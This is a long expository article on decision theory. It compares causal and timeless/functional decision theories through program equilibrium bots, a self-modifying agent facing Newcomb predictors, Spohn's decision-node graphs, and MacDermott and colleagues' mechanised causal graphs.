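DefectBot: 1 + 2c

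CliqueBot: 1 + 2c + q

A CDT programmer who thinks there is any chance of meeting CliqueBot should therefore submit CliqueBot. She can assume that her choice doesn't influence what the other programmer submits, and her causal graph needs no logical nodes. She is indifferent between CliqueBot and DefectBot only if she is certain she won't meet CliqueBot, so the equilibrium in which both defect is fragile.

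The table impressed orthonormal. He concluded that a clever CDT agent could act like TDT if it chose which mathematical object to output instead of choosing between cooperating and defecting. The object could be a rule that evaluates to one move or the other depending on the opponent's code. A CDT agent with a good model of the world would then act more like TDT than game theorists expected, "even without the benefit of self-modification". A more general claim in the discussion was that CDT with a sufficiently accurate causal graph is the same as TDT, and that people had known this for years. One reply was that such a graph would be an artificial hack that made up for bad decisions by twisting what causal graphs are supposed to mean.

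orthonormal soon marked his conclusion as false. "I was wrong that CDT would be capable" of using the table to act like TDT, he wrote. If a CDT agent treats its output as separate from the rest of the causal graph, it would still rather output a program that always defects than one that cooperates by way of Löb's theorem.

A small calculation supports him. Suppose a CDT program is already running, and can output either DefectBot or a program that copies the opponent's move. The opponent has read the CDT program's code, but not whatever that program is about to output. The do-formula therefore uses the same probability p that the opponent cooperates for both options:

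DefectBot: 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

copying program: 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

DefectBot is better by p. A conditional program can help get an opponent to cooperate only if the opponent can respond to it. Here it comes too late for the opponent to respond, so its only effect is to give up the chance to exploit an opponent who cooperates.

orthonormal also had a practical objection. An opponent can treat the four simple programs in 16 different ways, and a strategy that responds to all of these could do so in 2^16, or 65,536, ways. Searching that many strategies for equilibria would take a long time, whereas his own program only has to compare four scores. Vaniver thought the amount of work was about the same, since both methods have to deduce how the opponent treats each simple program. In any case, this is an objection to one way of searching. A programmer who already knows about CliqueBot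 can see that it beats DefectBot without listing every alternative.

### The programmer and the program

Vaniver was worried that these objections had been enough to change orthonormal's mind. Vaniver asked how it could be sensible for a program to treat its output as separate from the rest of the graph when an opponent has the program's source code. orthonormal answered that this is what CDT is, whether or not it is sensible.

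Vaniver replied that the basic decision was what source code to write, not what the program outputs. In Vaniver's diagram, one person chooses how to write X, another how to write Y, and a third how to write the game, and all three choices are uncaused. Their choices determine what the two programs output, and the outputs determine the payoff. Changing X's code may change Y's output as well as X's. Vaniver saw no reason for a CDT agent to imagine that it could change one output without risking a change in the other.

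Each of them was right about a different agent. The programmer acts before the opponent reads her code, so her choice causes the opponent's reply:

programmer's choice → code of X → opponent's reply

Once X is running, its code is a common cause of its output and the opponent's reply, as in the twin problem, so intervening on the output does not change the reply. The agent choosing X's code and X itself can use the same accurate physical graph and the same formula, but they get different answers because the first intervenes on the code and the second on the output.

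The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the player has to write a program to play for them and the predictor can read it before filling the boxes. CDT recommends writing a program that one-boxes, because the prediction is now an effect of what the player writes. One LessWrong user asked a few two-boxers about this case, and they all said they would write a program that one-boxes.

In the twin problem, the programmer follows CDT and writes "cooperate" if her code will run on both machines. In the smoking lesion problem, her code can't change whether anyone has a lesion, so she writes a program that smokes. She gives TDT's answer in all three tests without modifying herself. This is probably as close as standard CDT comes to making the claim true.

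But she passes the first two tests only because the prediction or the copying now happens after she chooses, rather than before, as in the original problems. If the predictor instead examines the programmer a day earlier, forecasts what she will write, and fills the box accordingly, the contents are fixed before she writes, so she writes a two-boxing program. Giving a CDT agent programs to choose from helps only if the prediction comes after the choice.

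Other commenters doubted that orthonormal had found anything new. One said the real game was between the programmers, who know their code will run as submitted. Submitting it is therefore a binding commitment, the commenter argued, and game theorists have long known that binding commitments solve most dilemmas. Another pointed out that the opponent's code must be completely accurate and must fully determine the opponent's move, so sharing it communicates a great deal even if the players never exchange a message. orthonormal agreed with the second point, but bet that some traditional game theorists would have thought it impossible to improve on CliqueBot, even with access to source code.

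### Program equilibrium

Economists had studied such games before LessWrong existed. In the 1980s, Ken Binmore considered players who are programs and can read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the usual term, "program equilibrium", in 2004. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, such that no programmer would gain by submitting a different one. Two CliqueBots are an example.

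Tennenholtz used the same comparison of texts to prove a more general result. In a game played only once, program equilibria can give the players any feasible combination of payoffs in which each gets at least what she could guarantee for herself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each programmer can guarantee herself 1 point by submitting DefectBot, so mutual cooperation qualifies because it gives each of them more than that.

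CliqueBot's condition for cooperating is too strict. If one programmer renames a variable, two otherwise identical CliqueBots will defect against each other. orthonormal considered a version that also cooperates with programs it can prove equivalent to itself, but rejected it as an ad hoc exception. That version would still fail to cooperate with many suitable partners, because two programs that could cooperate with each other may treat some third program differently and so not be equivalent.

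Mihaly Barasz and colleagues published a better solution in 2014. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. By Löb's theorem, two FairBots cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, but it does cooperate with CooperateBot, and so scores one point less than it would by defecting. PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. It therefore defects against CooperateBot but cooperates with FairBot and with itself, which is how orthonormal had wanted X to behave.

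Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources, so this kind of cooperation doesn't require an unlimited search for proofs. Caspar Oesterheld replaced proofs with simulation. His program cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Without that small probability, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

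These results show that programmers who reason causally can reach mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but not that a program running CDT would cooperate. FairBot follows its programmer's rule and doesn't calculate expected utilities. It cooperates once its opponent's cooperation is certain, even though defecting would then gain it a point.

Outside computer science, it is hard to see how anyone could know another agent's exact decision rule, as one commenter complained to orthonormal. But laws might serve as programs. Another commenter had co-written a climate policy paper in which two parliaments each pass a binding law that ties their country's emissions cuts to how far the other country commits to cut its own. The paper proves that the countries could not gain by deviating from an outcome, separately or together, exactly when that outcome is efficient and both prefer it to making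 no cuts. Passing a law is an ordinary causal act, so a parliament that followed CDT would have good reason to pass one.

### An agent that rewrites itself at noon

An agent that can edit its own code is in the same position as a programmer, except that the program it writes will replace it. *Decision Theories*, a primer by orthonormal, predicts that a CDT agent will rewrite itself if it expects problems in which a more advanced theory would do better, but adds that the new agent will only care about decisions that others make after the change.

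Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself at noon and will play two Newcomb games later that afternoon. The predictor bases one prediction on a scan of the agent taken at 13:00 and the other on a scan taken at 11:00. Each prediction is 99% reliable. At noon, the agent assigns probability p to the prediction from the 11:00 scan being "one-box". That scan is in the past, so p is the same for every program the agent could write.

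| Program written at noon | Game with the 13:00 scan | Game with the 11:00 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $990,000 | p × $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | $11,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| One-box only if the scan came after noon | $990,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

The third program is the best overall, so the agent writes it. *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes such a successor. The successor one-boxes if the predictor examined the successor's own code, but it treats the moment its parent wrote that code as having "magical significance".

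A TDT agent would one-box in both games. When the scan happens at 11:00, a good predictor can work out what the CDT agent will do at noon and therefore how its successor will play. She leaves box B empty, so p is about 0.01 and the successor can expect about $11,000, whereas a TDT agent could expect $990,000. The CDT agent was never in a position to get the million, although by its own reckoning it gained $1,000 by writing the exception for earlier scans.

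In a LessWrong exchange about a similar case, one participant argued that a CDT agent has no motive to write the exception, because at the moment of rewriting it is choosing between a plain TDT program and a TDT program with an extra clause, not between one box and two. Another replied that the clause is worth $1,000, because rewriting can't affect a box whose contents depend on an earlier scan, so the agent sees only the additional money in box A. The first participant later traced the disagreement to an ambiguity about self-modification. CDT in its usual form doesn't include self-modification, so anyone who adds it has to decide whether the old algorithm may dictate the new one's decisions in particular cases.

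If the agent could only keep CDT or adopt plain TDT, it would adopt TDT, since it would gain $979,000 in the game with the later scan and lose only $1,000 in the other. But if the agent can write any program it likes, it can gain the $979,000 without losing the $1,000. A CDT agent becomes a true TDT agent only if something prevents it from adding the clause that keeps the $1,000.

Another objector imagined a CDT agent that wants to maximize paperclips. It can keep control, hand control to a successor with the exception clause, or hand it to one that reasons as TDT does about every prediction. The objector expected it to choose the third option, because that successor would win more resources and so make more paperclips. He then conceded that he had assumed launching a successor would force the predictor to update her prediction. If she updates, her prediction comes after the rewriting, and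 the clause makes no difference. If she doesn't, the successor without the clause forgoes $1,000.

A commenter on orthonormal's primer suggested that the successor's choice depends on whether the physical event of rewriting causally influenced the other agent's decision, not merely on whether that decision came after noon. Suppose a predictor decides at 14:00 but relies entirely on a snapshot of the agent from 11:00. Her decision may be an excellent forecast of what the new program will do, but the rewriting at noon had no influence on it, so the successor two-boxes against her. It would one-box against a predictor who reached the same conclusion by watching the new program at work. The rewriting also can't influence decisions made too far away for a signal from it to arrive in time, so the successor disregards those too. orthonormal accepted the correction and said he had given up a little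 accuracy to make the primer easier for beginners.

The same distinction matters when the agent has a twin. If the agent rewrites itself at noon and someone copies it at 13:00, both players will run the program it wrote, so it writes "cooperate". If someone copies it at 11:00 instead, each copy decides separately at noon what to become, and neither copy's rewriting causes the other's. If they won't be able to read each other's new code before they play, each reasons that defecting is worth a point more whatever the other writes. Both therefore turn themselves into defectors, even though they are perfect copies and would both do better by cooperating. If they will be able to read the code, each can write something like FairBot, as two programmers would.

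Some people think self-modification solves the problem well enough. One LessWrong participant argued that a CDT agent only has to move first, which is reasonable to assume when nobody knows whether or when a predictor will appear. CDT also has the advantage of being definable in one line of mathematics, which the participant didn't know how to do for TDT. Moving first may be a good reason to expect a CDT agent to do well in future encounters, but it doesn't help an agent that has already been scanned, or two copies that separated before either could rewrite itself.

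Two-boxers can accept that the agent should rewrite itself without changing their minds about Newcomb's problem. It may be rational to turn oneself into almost anything if a sufficiently rich person rewards it. At noon, CDT recommends becoming an agent that one-boxes after a 13:00 scan, because this causes a large expected gain. When the successor later faces the boxes, taking both would still get it $1,000 more than taking one. A two-boxer can therefore say that it was rational to create the successor but that its one-boxing is irrational.

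## Intervening on an intention or a policy

An agent that writes a program before the prediction can get the million by ordinary causation. An agent that hasn't written a program still had a mental state, such as an intention or a policy, that the predictor could examine. Some theorists think this is enough for CDT to recommend one-boxing. Their causal graph includes only physical nodes, with none for abstract computations, and they treat the agent as choosing that earlier state rather than the bodily act.

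### The toxin puzzle and the decision node

In the 1970s, Wolfgang Spohn argued against having credences in one's own options and was a committed two-boxer. He later came to find the two-boxers' complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality self-pitying. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) argues that causal decision theorists should take one box and can do so without giving up CDT.

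He introduces his method with the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if by midnight you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. She will read your intention with a brain scanner, and the payment depends only on the scan, not on whether you drink. You would gladly be sick for $10,000. But by noon the scan will be over, and you will have no reason to drink. If you foresee this, it is hard to see how you could form the intention.

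Spohn's first graph for this puzzle contains only your act and the events around it:

drinking → sickness

scan → reward

He calls this a decision graph. No arrows lead into its action node, so it is the graph that remains after the do-formula's surgery. An agent that uses it won't drink, because drinking causes nothing but sickness. But the graph leaves out the intention, so Spohn adds a *decision node*, which stands for the agent's whole decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires that lead it to settle on an act. He calls the enlarged graph reflexive, because it describes the agent's deciding as well as what the agent is deciding about.

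If you make up your mind only at noon, your decision comes after the scan and can't affect it. But the scientist asked you to be decided by midnight, and in that case your decision causes both the scan result and the drinking:

decision → drinking → sickness

decision → scan → reward

Now the decision to drink brings $10,000 as well as the sickness, so it is the better choice. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so at noon you drink without further thought.

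His graph for Newcomb's problem has the same shape:

decision → act → payoff

decision → prediction → payoff

This is the four-node graph in which standard CDT two-boxes, except that the predisposition node now stands for the agent's decision.

Adding a decision node doesn't lead to one-boxing by itself, as Spohn had already pointed out in *Dependency Equilibria*, an earlier and longer paper. Eells also gave the decision its own node, but in his graph some further factor causes both the decision and the prediction:

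further factor → decision → act

further factor → prediction

Once the agent knows its decision, its act gives it no more evidence about the further factor, so the agent takes both boxes. In Spohn's graph, the prediction is an effect of the decision itself. He doesn't think such side effects are unusual, since people's intentions also show in their faces and gestures.

### Removing the decision node again

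A standard causal theorist could accept Spohn's graph, apply the do-formula to the act, and still two-box. Spohn avoids this by turning the larger graph back into a smaller one, which the agent uses to decide. He deletes the decision node because it stands for the agent's whole view of the problem, so it can't also be one item within that view. He then adds arrows to preserve the correlations that the node explained. If the node was the middle of a chain, an arrow now runs from the first node to the last. If it was a common cause of two nodes, an arrow now joins them. Finally, he cuts all arrows into the act.

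The arrow between two effects of a common cause needs a direction. In causal graphs generally, Spohn draws it from the earlier effect to the later one. The prediction comes before the act, so the arrow would run from the prediction to the act, the final cut would remove it, and the agent would two-box. But he makes an exception when the deleted node is the agent's own decision. The arrow then always starts at the act, even if it has to run backwards in time:

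act → payoff

act → prediction → payoff

This arrow remains after the intervention. If the agent always carries out its decision, and the predictor reads decisions correctly 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Spohn calls the new arrow a "shadow arrow". It is what remains of the common cause after the decision node is removed, and he denies that it represents any influence on the past.

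He defends the exception by arguing that the timing of a side effect shouldn't matter. Suppose a decision has one side effect before the act and another after it. His general rule would keep the arrow from the act to the later side effect but cut the arrow from the earlier side effect to the act, even though the decision causes both side effects in the same way.

This is a good argument for treating the two side effects alike, but the standard do-formula also treats them alike. It cuts the arrow from the decision to the act while the decision node is still in the graph, so neither side effect varies with the act. An agent that cuts the arrow before deleting the decision node takes both boxes, while an agent that follows Spohn's order and deletes the node first takes one. To justify his order, we would have to say that evaluating an act means evaluating the decision that would produce it.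 That is very close to premise 3 of the original argument, that the choice is an intervention on the deciding process.

Spohn's method does give the causal answer in the smoking lesion problem. The lesion causes both the decision to smoke and the cancer, but the decision doesn't cause the cancer. Deleting the decision node leaves an arrow from the lesion to smoking, which the cut removes. The deletion creates no shadow arrow from smoking to cancer, so the agent smokes. This is why Spohn says he hasn't become an evidential decision theorist. He counts a correlation between an act and an earlier event as a reason only if the agent's own decision is the common cause.

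He also describes a perverse variant in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. In that case, he thinks, a rational agent wouldn't smoke, and wouldn't even have the desire. A standard causal theorist would reply that someone who already has the desire can't undo the harm by abstaining, so she may as well smoke. Spohn's verdict makes sense if the agent can choose her desires and her act together, but people can rarely choose their desires this way.

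### Was the agent committed all along?

One objection is that the agent controls its act but not the earlier state. The scientist in the toxin puzzle asks for an early decision. But a player in Newcomb's problem may first hear about the game when she is standing in front of the boxes, and by then her decision is too late to cause the prediction.

Spohn replies that she may start deliberating only then but have decided earlier. Perhaps she was committed to one-boxing all along because she is rational, and finds this out by deliberating. The predictor could have foreseen her choice by observing how consistently rational she was. Similarly, you may never have asked yourself whether there are polar bears in Africa, but you already believed there were none. Spohn concedes that this may be a weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but insists it is the only one.

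On this reply, an agent who never prepared for the game could still have caused the box to be full. But the reply is less helpful to an agent deciding what to do now, because she does not seem to choose her commitment while she deliberates. If she was already committed to one-boxing, she will discover this and leave rich, but if she was committed to two-boxing, she will discover that the box is almost certainly empty.

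Spohn also argues from the agent's point of view. An observer can say that nothing is settled until the last moment, since people change their minds. But an agent can't see one act as subject to two of her own decisions, because if she expects to decide again tomorrow, she hasn't decided today. She must therefore put a single decision node in her graph. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the node belongs before the prediction.

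Spohn also requires the agent to be certain which decision situation it is in, and this self-knowledge can conflict with one-boxing. As Demski's result showed, an agent that already knows the cause of its act learns nothing about the prediction from the act, so it two-boxes. Spohn avoids this by leaving the agent's certainty out of the smaller graph. He relies on his earlier thesis that an agent's beliefs about what it will do follow from its decision, so they can't help to determine it. The agent must therefore treat its decision as still open, even though it is certain what the decision is.

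Yudkowsky argues from outcomes that it shouldn't matter when the agent decides. The predictor is equally accurate about people who choose on the spot and people who resolved beforehand, so one-boxers of both kinds get the same million. He suggests that an agent is inconsistent over time if it would one-box when resolving early but two-box when deciding late. He anticipates the causal theorist's reply that the early resolver causes the million to be there while the late one-boxer only receives it, but he doesn't claim to have refuted it.

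The same standard counts against EDT in a case he calls Newcomb's Soda. Experimenters give half their subjects a soda that creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other half a soda that creates one for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda later gets $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. Of the people who choose each flavour, 90% drank the matching soda. An EDT agent eats chocolate because doing so is evidence that it drank the chocolate soda, although before drinking the soda it would have committed to eating vanilla. Spohn's method gives vanilla at both times. The soda causes both the desire and the million, so there is no shadow arrow from the ice cream to the soda.

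### Dependency equilibria

Spohn's method is harder to apply to a twin. Each player has her own decision situation, and neither player's decision causes the other's act. The graph looks like Eells's, with the shared source code as the further factor, so deleting one player's decision node creates no shadow arrow to the other player's act.

Spohn (2007), in a shorter paper also called *Dependency Equilibria*, takes a different approach to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices are independent. Spohn drops this assumption and starts with a joint probability distribution over pairs of moves. Each player calculates the expected payoff of each of her moves, conditional on making it. The distribution is a *dependency equilibrium* if every move that a player makes with positive probability has at least as high an expected payoff as her other moves. Both players therefore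 use EDT's formula with the same joint distribution.

With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, one family of these equilibria depends on a single number x between 0 and 1, which is the probability that each player cooperates:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | ½x(1 + x) | ½x(1 − x) |
| Ann defects | ½x(1 − x) | ½(1 − x)(2 − x) |

If x is ½, the four probabilities are 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 3/8. Given that Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability 0.75, so cooperating is worth 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 to her. Given that she defects, he cooperates with probability 0.25, so defecting is worth 3 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 1.5. The two moves are equally good for her, and the same is true for Bob.

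In general, both moves are worth 1 + x. At x = 0 both players defect and get 1 point each, and at x = 1 both cooperate and get 2. When both are certain to cooperate, probabilities conditional on defecting are undefined, because defecting has probability zero. Spohn therefore defines the equilibrium as the limit of a sequence of distributions in which every pair of moves has a positive probability.

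The game theorist Robert Aumann had already allowed players' moves to be correlated in his *correlated equilibrium*. A mediator picks a pair of moves at random and tells each player only her own part. No player can expect to gain by disobeying, given what she can infer from her instruction about the other player's move. But when she considers disobeying, she holds the probabilities of the other player's moves fixed. Defecting therefore always earns her one point more than cooperating, and mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a dependency equilibrium, the probabilities of the other player's moves can change with the move she is considering.

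Spohn at first put aside the idea of dependency equilibria because he doubted that it made sense. The equilibria seem to require each player's act to cause the other's, which is impossible. He later came to think that a common cause is enough. In a later paper, *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus point out that the two criminals in the original prisoner's dilemma story had a long career together, during which their beliefs and desires influenced each other. Separating them in prison doesn't undo this influence.

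They anticipate the objection that a player's choice is an intervention, which cuts it off from any common cause. They reply that decision theory itself explains an act as the effect of an agent's beliefs and desires, so the players can recognise that their acts have causes. This explains where the correlation comes from, but not why a player should count it in favour of cooperating. The lesion also explains the correlation between smoking and cancer, but Spohn doesn't think that correlation is a reason to give up smoking.

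Spohn also says the players are free to maintain their entanglement, which makes it rational to cooperate, or to break it, in which case they defect. A player who follows standard CDT would break it to gain a point. Even players who never break it may end up defecting, because every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. Cooperation can therefore be rational under Spohn's theory, but the theory doesn't require it.

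Spohn's account of Newcomb's problem suggests another way to reach cooperation. If the agent was already committed to cooperating when someone copied it, its decision caused both players' acts. Deleting the decision node would then create a shadow arrow from the agent's act to its twin's, and the agent would cooperate. But this requires the agent to have been committed all along, which Spohn identified as the weak point of his account.

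### A node for every rule

A decision situation is hard to define precisely, since it includes everything an agent believes and wants. MacDermott and colleagues use a more limited idea, the *mechanised* causal graph. Every ordinary variable in such a graph has a second node for the rule that sets its probabilities, given its direct causes. For the agent's act, this rule is the agent's policy, which specifies what the agent does for each thing it might observe. Leaving out the rule for the payoff, the graph for Newcomb's problem is:

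policy → act → payoff

policy → prediction rule → prediction → payoff

The policy now explains why the act matches the prediction, so the graph no longer needs a predisposition node. Intervening on the act deletes the arrow from the policy to the act, and the agent two-boxes as before. Intervening on the policy leaves its paths to the act and the prediction in place, so if the policy is to one-box, the box is 99% likely to be full.

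MacDermott and colleagues use these graphs to classify decision theories by two distinctions. An evidential theory conditions, a causal theory intervenes in a physical graph, and a functional theory intervenes in a logical one. An *updateful* theory evaluates acts given what the agent has observed, while an *updateless* theory evaluates policies without conditioning on any observations. The combinations give six theories. If E[U | …] is the expected utility given whatever follows the bar, their formulas are:

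- EDT: E[U | act, observations]
- CDT: E[U | do(act), observations], in a physical graph
- Updateful FDT: E[U | do(act), observations], in a logical graph
- Updateless EDT: E[U | policy]
- Updateless CDT: E[U | do(policy)], in a physical graph
- FDT: E[U | do(policy)], in a logical graph

For updateful FDT, they suggest reversing the arrow between the policy and the act, since choosing an act logically affects the agent's policy. The prediction is then downstream of the act, as in Spohn's smaller graph, and they note a resemblance to his theory.

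To test the six theories, they add a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will one-box on seeing it there. The agent then looks at the boxes and chooses. The theories give these verdicts:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
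| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

(One sentence in their text has CDT one-boxing when the boxes are transparent, but this is a slip, because the argument they give for it supports two-boxing.)

In the table, EDT has the same row as updateful FDT, and updateless EDT has the same row as FDT. The smoking lesion problem, which is not in the table, would separate the theories in each pair. MacDermott and colleagues say that updateless EDT seems to disagree with FDT only on problems like this one, which some philosophers consider badly defined. Updateless CDT smokes, because intervening on the policy deletes any arrow from the lesion to the policy. It therefore passes two of the three tests for acting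 like TDT and fails only against the twin.

### Why the twin's policy is not downstream

Updateless CDT defects because the physical graph gives each player a separate policy:

source code → agent's policy → agent's act

source code → twin's policy → twin's act

Each machine compiles the shared source code separately, so intervening on the agent's policy deletes the arrow from the code to that policy and does not affect the twin. Defecting therefore again earns the agent one more point than cooperating.

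In the logical graph, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to the twin's, so the agent cooperates. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to this approach. One could in principle learn the effects of a physical intervention by assigning policies to players at random, but nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would learn the effects of a logical one.

The agent could also cooperate without a logical graph if it intervened one step further upstream, on the source code, since physical arrows run from there to both players. A programmer who writes the code for both machines intervenes there. But an agent that is already running didn't write its source code, and if it may treat any cause of its policy as its choice, it may also treat the lesion as its choice. Setting the lesion to "absent" lowers the risk of cancer from 99% to 1%, so an agent that chose this far upstream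 would choose not to have the lesion, and would probably give up smoking. So anyone who moves the intervention upstream needs a reason to stop at a particular node.

The case of the twin also raises a doubt about updateless CDT's one-boxing. MacDermott and colleagues say that the physical and logical graphs for Newcomb's problem are the same. This is true if the predictor learned the agent's policy by examining the agent after its code had compiled. But if she instead compiled the source code on her own machine, her copy would be in the twin's position, and changing the compiled result on the agent's machine would not change her prediction. Updateless CDT would two-box against her, even if she was just as accurate. Choosing policies instead of acts therefore makes the agent one-box only if the predictor's information came from the policy itself, rather than from something that also produced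 the policy.

### Choosing a policy and ignoring what one sees

Updateless theories differ from updateful ones in two easily confused ways. An updateless agent chooses a policy instead of an act, and it ignores its observations when it evaluates that policy. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing relevant before it chooses, so only the first difference can matter. Both matter when the boxes are transparent.

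Suppose the agent sees a million dollars in box B. If it takes that observation into account, one-boxing is worth exactly $1,000,000 and two-boxing exactly $1,001,000. Even an EDT agent takes both boxes, because its act can't tell it anything about contents it has already seen. An agent that evaluates policies without using the observation has four to compare. If the predictor is 99% accurate about how the agent would respond to a full box, their values are:

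| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| one box | both boxes | $990,010 |
| one box | one box | $990,000 |
| both boxes | both boxes | $11,000 |
| both boxes | one box | $10,010 |

The best policy is to take the thousand if box B is empty and leave it if box B holds the million. The extra $10 comes from the 1% of games in which the predictor wrongly leaves box B empty and the agent takes the thousand.

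We can separate the two changes by making them one at a time in the physical graph:

| What the agent sets | Uses its observation? | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb, box B full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | yes | both boxes | both boxes |
| Act | no | both boxes | both boxes |
| Policy | yes | one box | both boxes |
| Policy | no | one box | one box |

When the boxes are transparent, MacDermott and colleagues point out, an agent one-boxes only if it both sets its policy instead of its act and ignores its observation. An agent that sets its policy but still uses its observation knows that box B is full, so it expects $1,000 more from a policy of taking both boxes. An agent that ignores its observation but sets its act doesn't know what is in box B, but it thinks its act doesn't affect the contents, so it also takes both.

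They also say it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent who uses her observations would act differently if she chose a policy instead of an act. That may be true for evidential theories, but ordinary Newcomb's problem is a counterexample for causal ones. It involves no observations to use or ignore, yet CDT two-boxes and updateless CDT one-boxes. A defender of CDT who wants only to one-box in the ordinary problem therefore needs to choose policies, but doesn't need to ignore anything she sees.

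The case for ignoring observations is that agents who do so get more money. CDT and EDT agents nearly always find box B empty, because the predictor knows they would take both boxes if it were full, and their expected winnings are about $11,000. Both kinds of agent would bind themselves to a better policy if they could do so before the prediction. An updateless agent doesn't need to bind itself, because it already acts as it would have wanted to bind itself to act. The obvious objection is that it gives up $1,000 while looking at a million that nobody can now take away. Spohn's reply that the agent was committed all along could be extended to this case, but only if the agent was committed to a response to a full box, not just to an act.

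Transparent boxes also show why an accurate graph should connect the prediction to a policy rather than an act. Suppose the predictor tried to forecast whether the agent will one-box, and the agent's policy was to one-box if and only if box B is empty. Any prediction would be wrong. The graph would need an arrow from the act to the prediction and another from the prediction, which the agent can see, back to the act, but causal graphs can't contain such loops. If the predictor instead forecasts how the agent would respond to a full box, the prediction depends on the policy, and the loop disappears.

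### Which of the six is TDT?

A TDT agent cooperates with an exact twin, unlike a CDT or updateless CDT agent. It also smokes in the smoking lesion problem, where both evidential theories have trouble. Of these theories, TDT could therefore match only updateful FDT or FDT, which differ only when the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent.

Under Yudkowsky's rule, the agent chooses an output for the computation it is currently running. As he states it, the rule doesn't require the agent to choose a whole policy or disregard what it has seen, so the closest match is updateful FDT. This is an inference from the rule's wording, however, and Yudkowsky says a formal version would need further steps related to ratifiability.

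The match also depends on how the agent combines an observation with an intervention. An updateful FDT agent supposes a different output while conditioning on the full box, so it expects $1,001,000 from taking both. But in TDT's graph, the contents of box B are downstream of the output. An agent could use its observation to learn about its situation, then set the output and recompute everything downstream, including the contents of the box it is looking at. It would conclude that if it took both boxes, box B would almost certainly have been empty, so it would take one. The informal rule allows either procedure, so it doesn't determine whether a TDT agent that sees the million takes one box or both.

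## Treating the prediction as an effect of the choice

Spohn's method leaves an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction, though he denies that the act influences the past. Some defenders of CDT, who often cite him, argue for the same arrow for a simpler reason. They think that if the predictor can't be wrong, any graph without the arrow is inaccurate. An agent with a graph that includes the arrow would one-box by applying the standard do-formula to its bodily act, without using logical nodes or choosing a policy.

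### The argument from perfect prediction

Against a perfect predictor, an agent that uses the cut graph considers two outcomes that can't happen: $1,001,000 for two-boxing and nothing for one-boxing. For the match between act and prediction to survive the intervention, the prediction has to be downstream of the act:

act → prediction → payoff

act → payoff

The predictor's accuracy is now the probability that the prediction matches whichever act the agent sets:

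| Predictor's accuracy | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

EDT gives the same values, because this graph has no arrows into the act for the do-formula to delete.

The argument supports only the first row. A predictor who is right 99% of the time is sometimes wrong, so all four outcomes are possible, and a two-boxer's graph doesn't include anything the problem rules out. To support the second row, a defender has to claim that the predictor would be right with probability 0.99 whichever act the agent performed. Two-boxers accept the 99% as a fact about the people who have played but deny this claim.

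Some defenders reduce the model to a single choice between a million dollars and a thousand, where CDT takes the million. They argue that a decision theory only picks the best option in the model it receives, so the modeller is at fault if the model allows outcomes that the problem excludes. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't settle which model is right. Leaving out the outcomes where the prediction doesn't match the choice has the same effect as drawing an arrow from the choice to the prediction, since the choice then determines what is in the box.

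### Being right without the arrow

The obvious objection is that the prediction comes before the act. Defenders answer that the mathematics of causal graphs does not involve time. Nearly all the fundamental laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time, and the everyday direction of causation seems to arise because entropy (roughly, disorder) tends to increase. In a region of the universe where entropy decreased, arrows might have to run from later events to earlier ones. But this shows only that backward arrows are conceivable. Newcomb's predictor lives in a region like ours, where she examines the player before filling the box.

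A second objection is that arrows should stand for physical influence. According to MacDermott and colleagues, a causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. Suppose that intervening on the act means pushing the agent's arm towards one box or two after the predictor has left. The prediction then stays the same, however accurate the predictor has been. Someone who defends the arrow from the act to the prediction must therefore mean a different intervention, such as changing the agent's decision together with whatever made it predictable. This defence relies on premise 3 of the original argument, that the choice is an intervention on the deciding process.

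A predictor can be perfectly accurate without the future affecting the past. Laplace's demon is an imaginary being that knows the exact present state of the world and calculates the future from the laws of physics. In a deterministic world it would never be wrong about what you will do, yet its forecasts would depend only on earlier events. The demon is therefore a counterexample to some defenders' claim that a perfect predictor is in effect a time traveller because she sees the future as clearly as the present.

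The argument also gives the wrong result for a lesion so reliable that everyone who has it smokes and nobody else does. It implies that a graph without an arrow from smoking to the lesion is inaccurate, because that graph allows smokers without lesions. With the arrow added, a CDT agent gives up smoking and fails the third test. A defender could reply that nobody in this case really has a choice about smoking, but then a two-boxer could say the same about players who face a perfect predictor.

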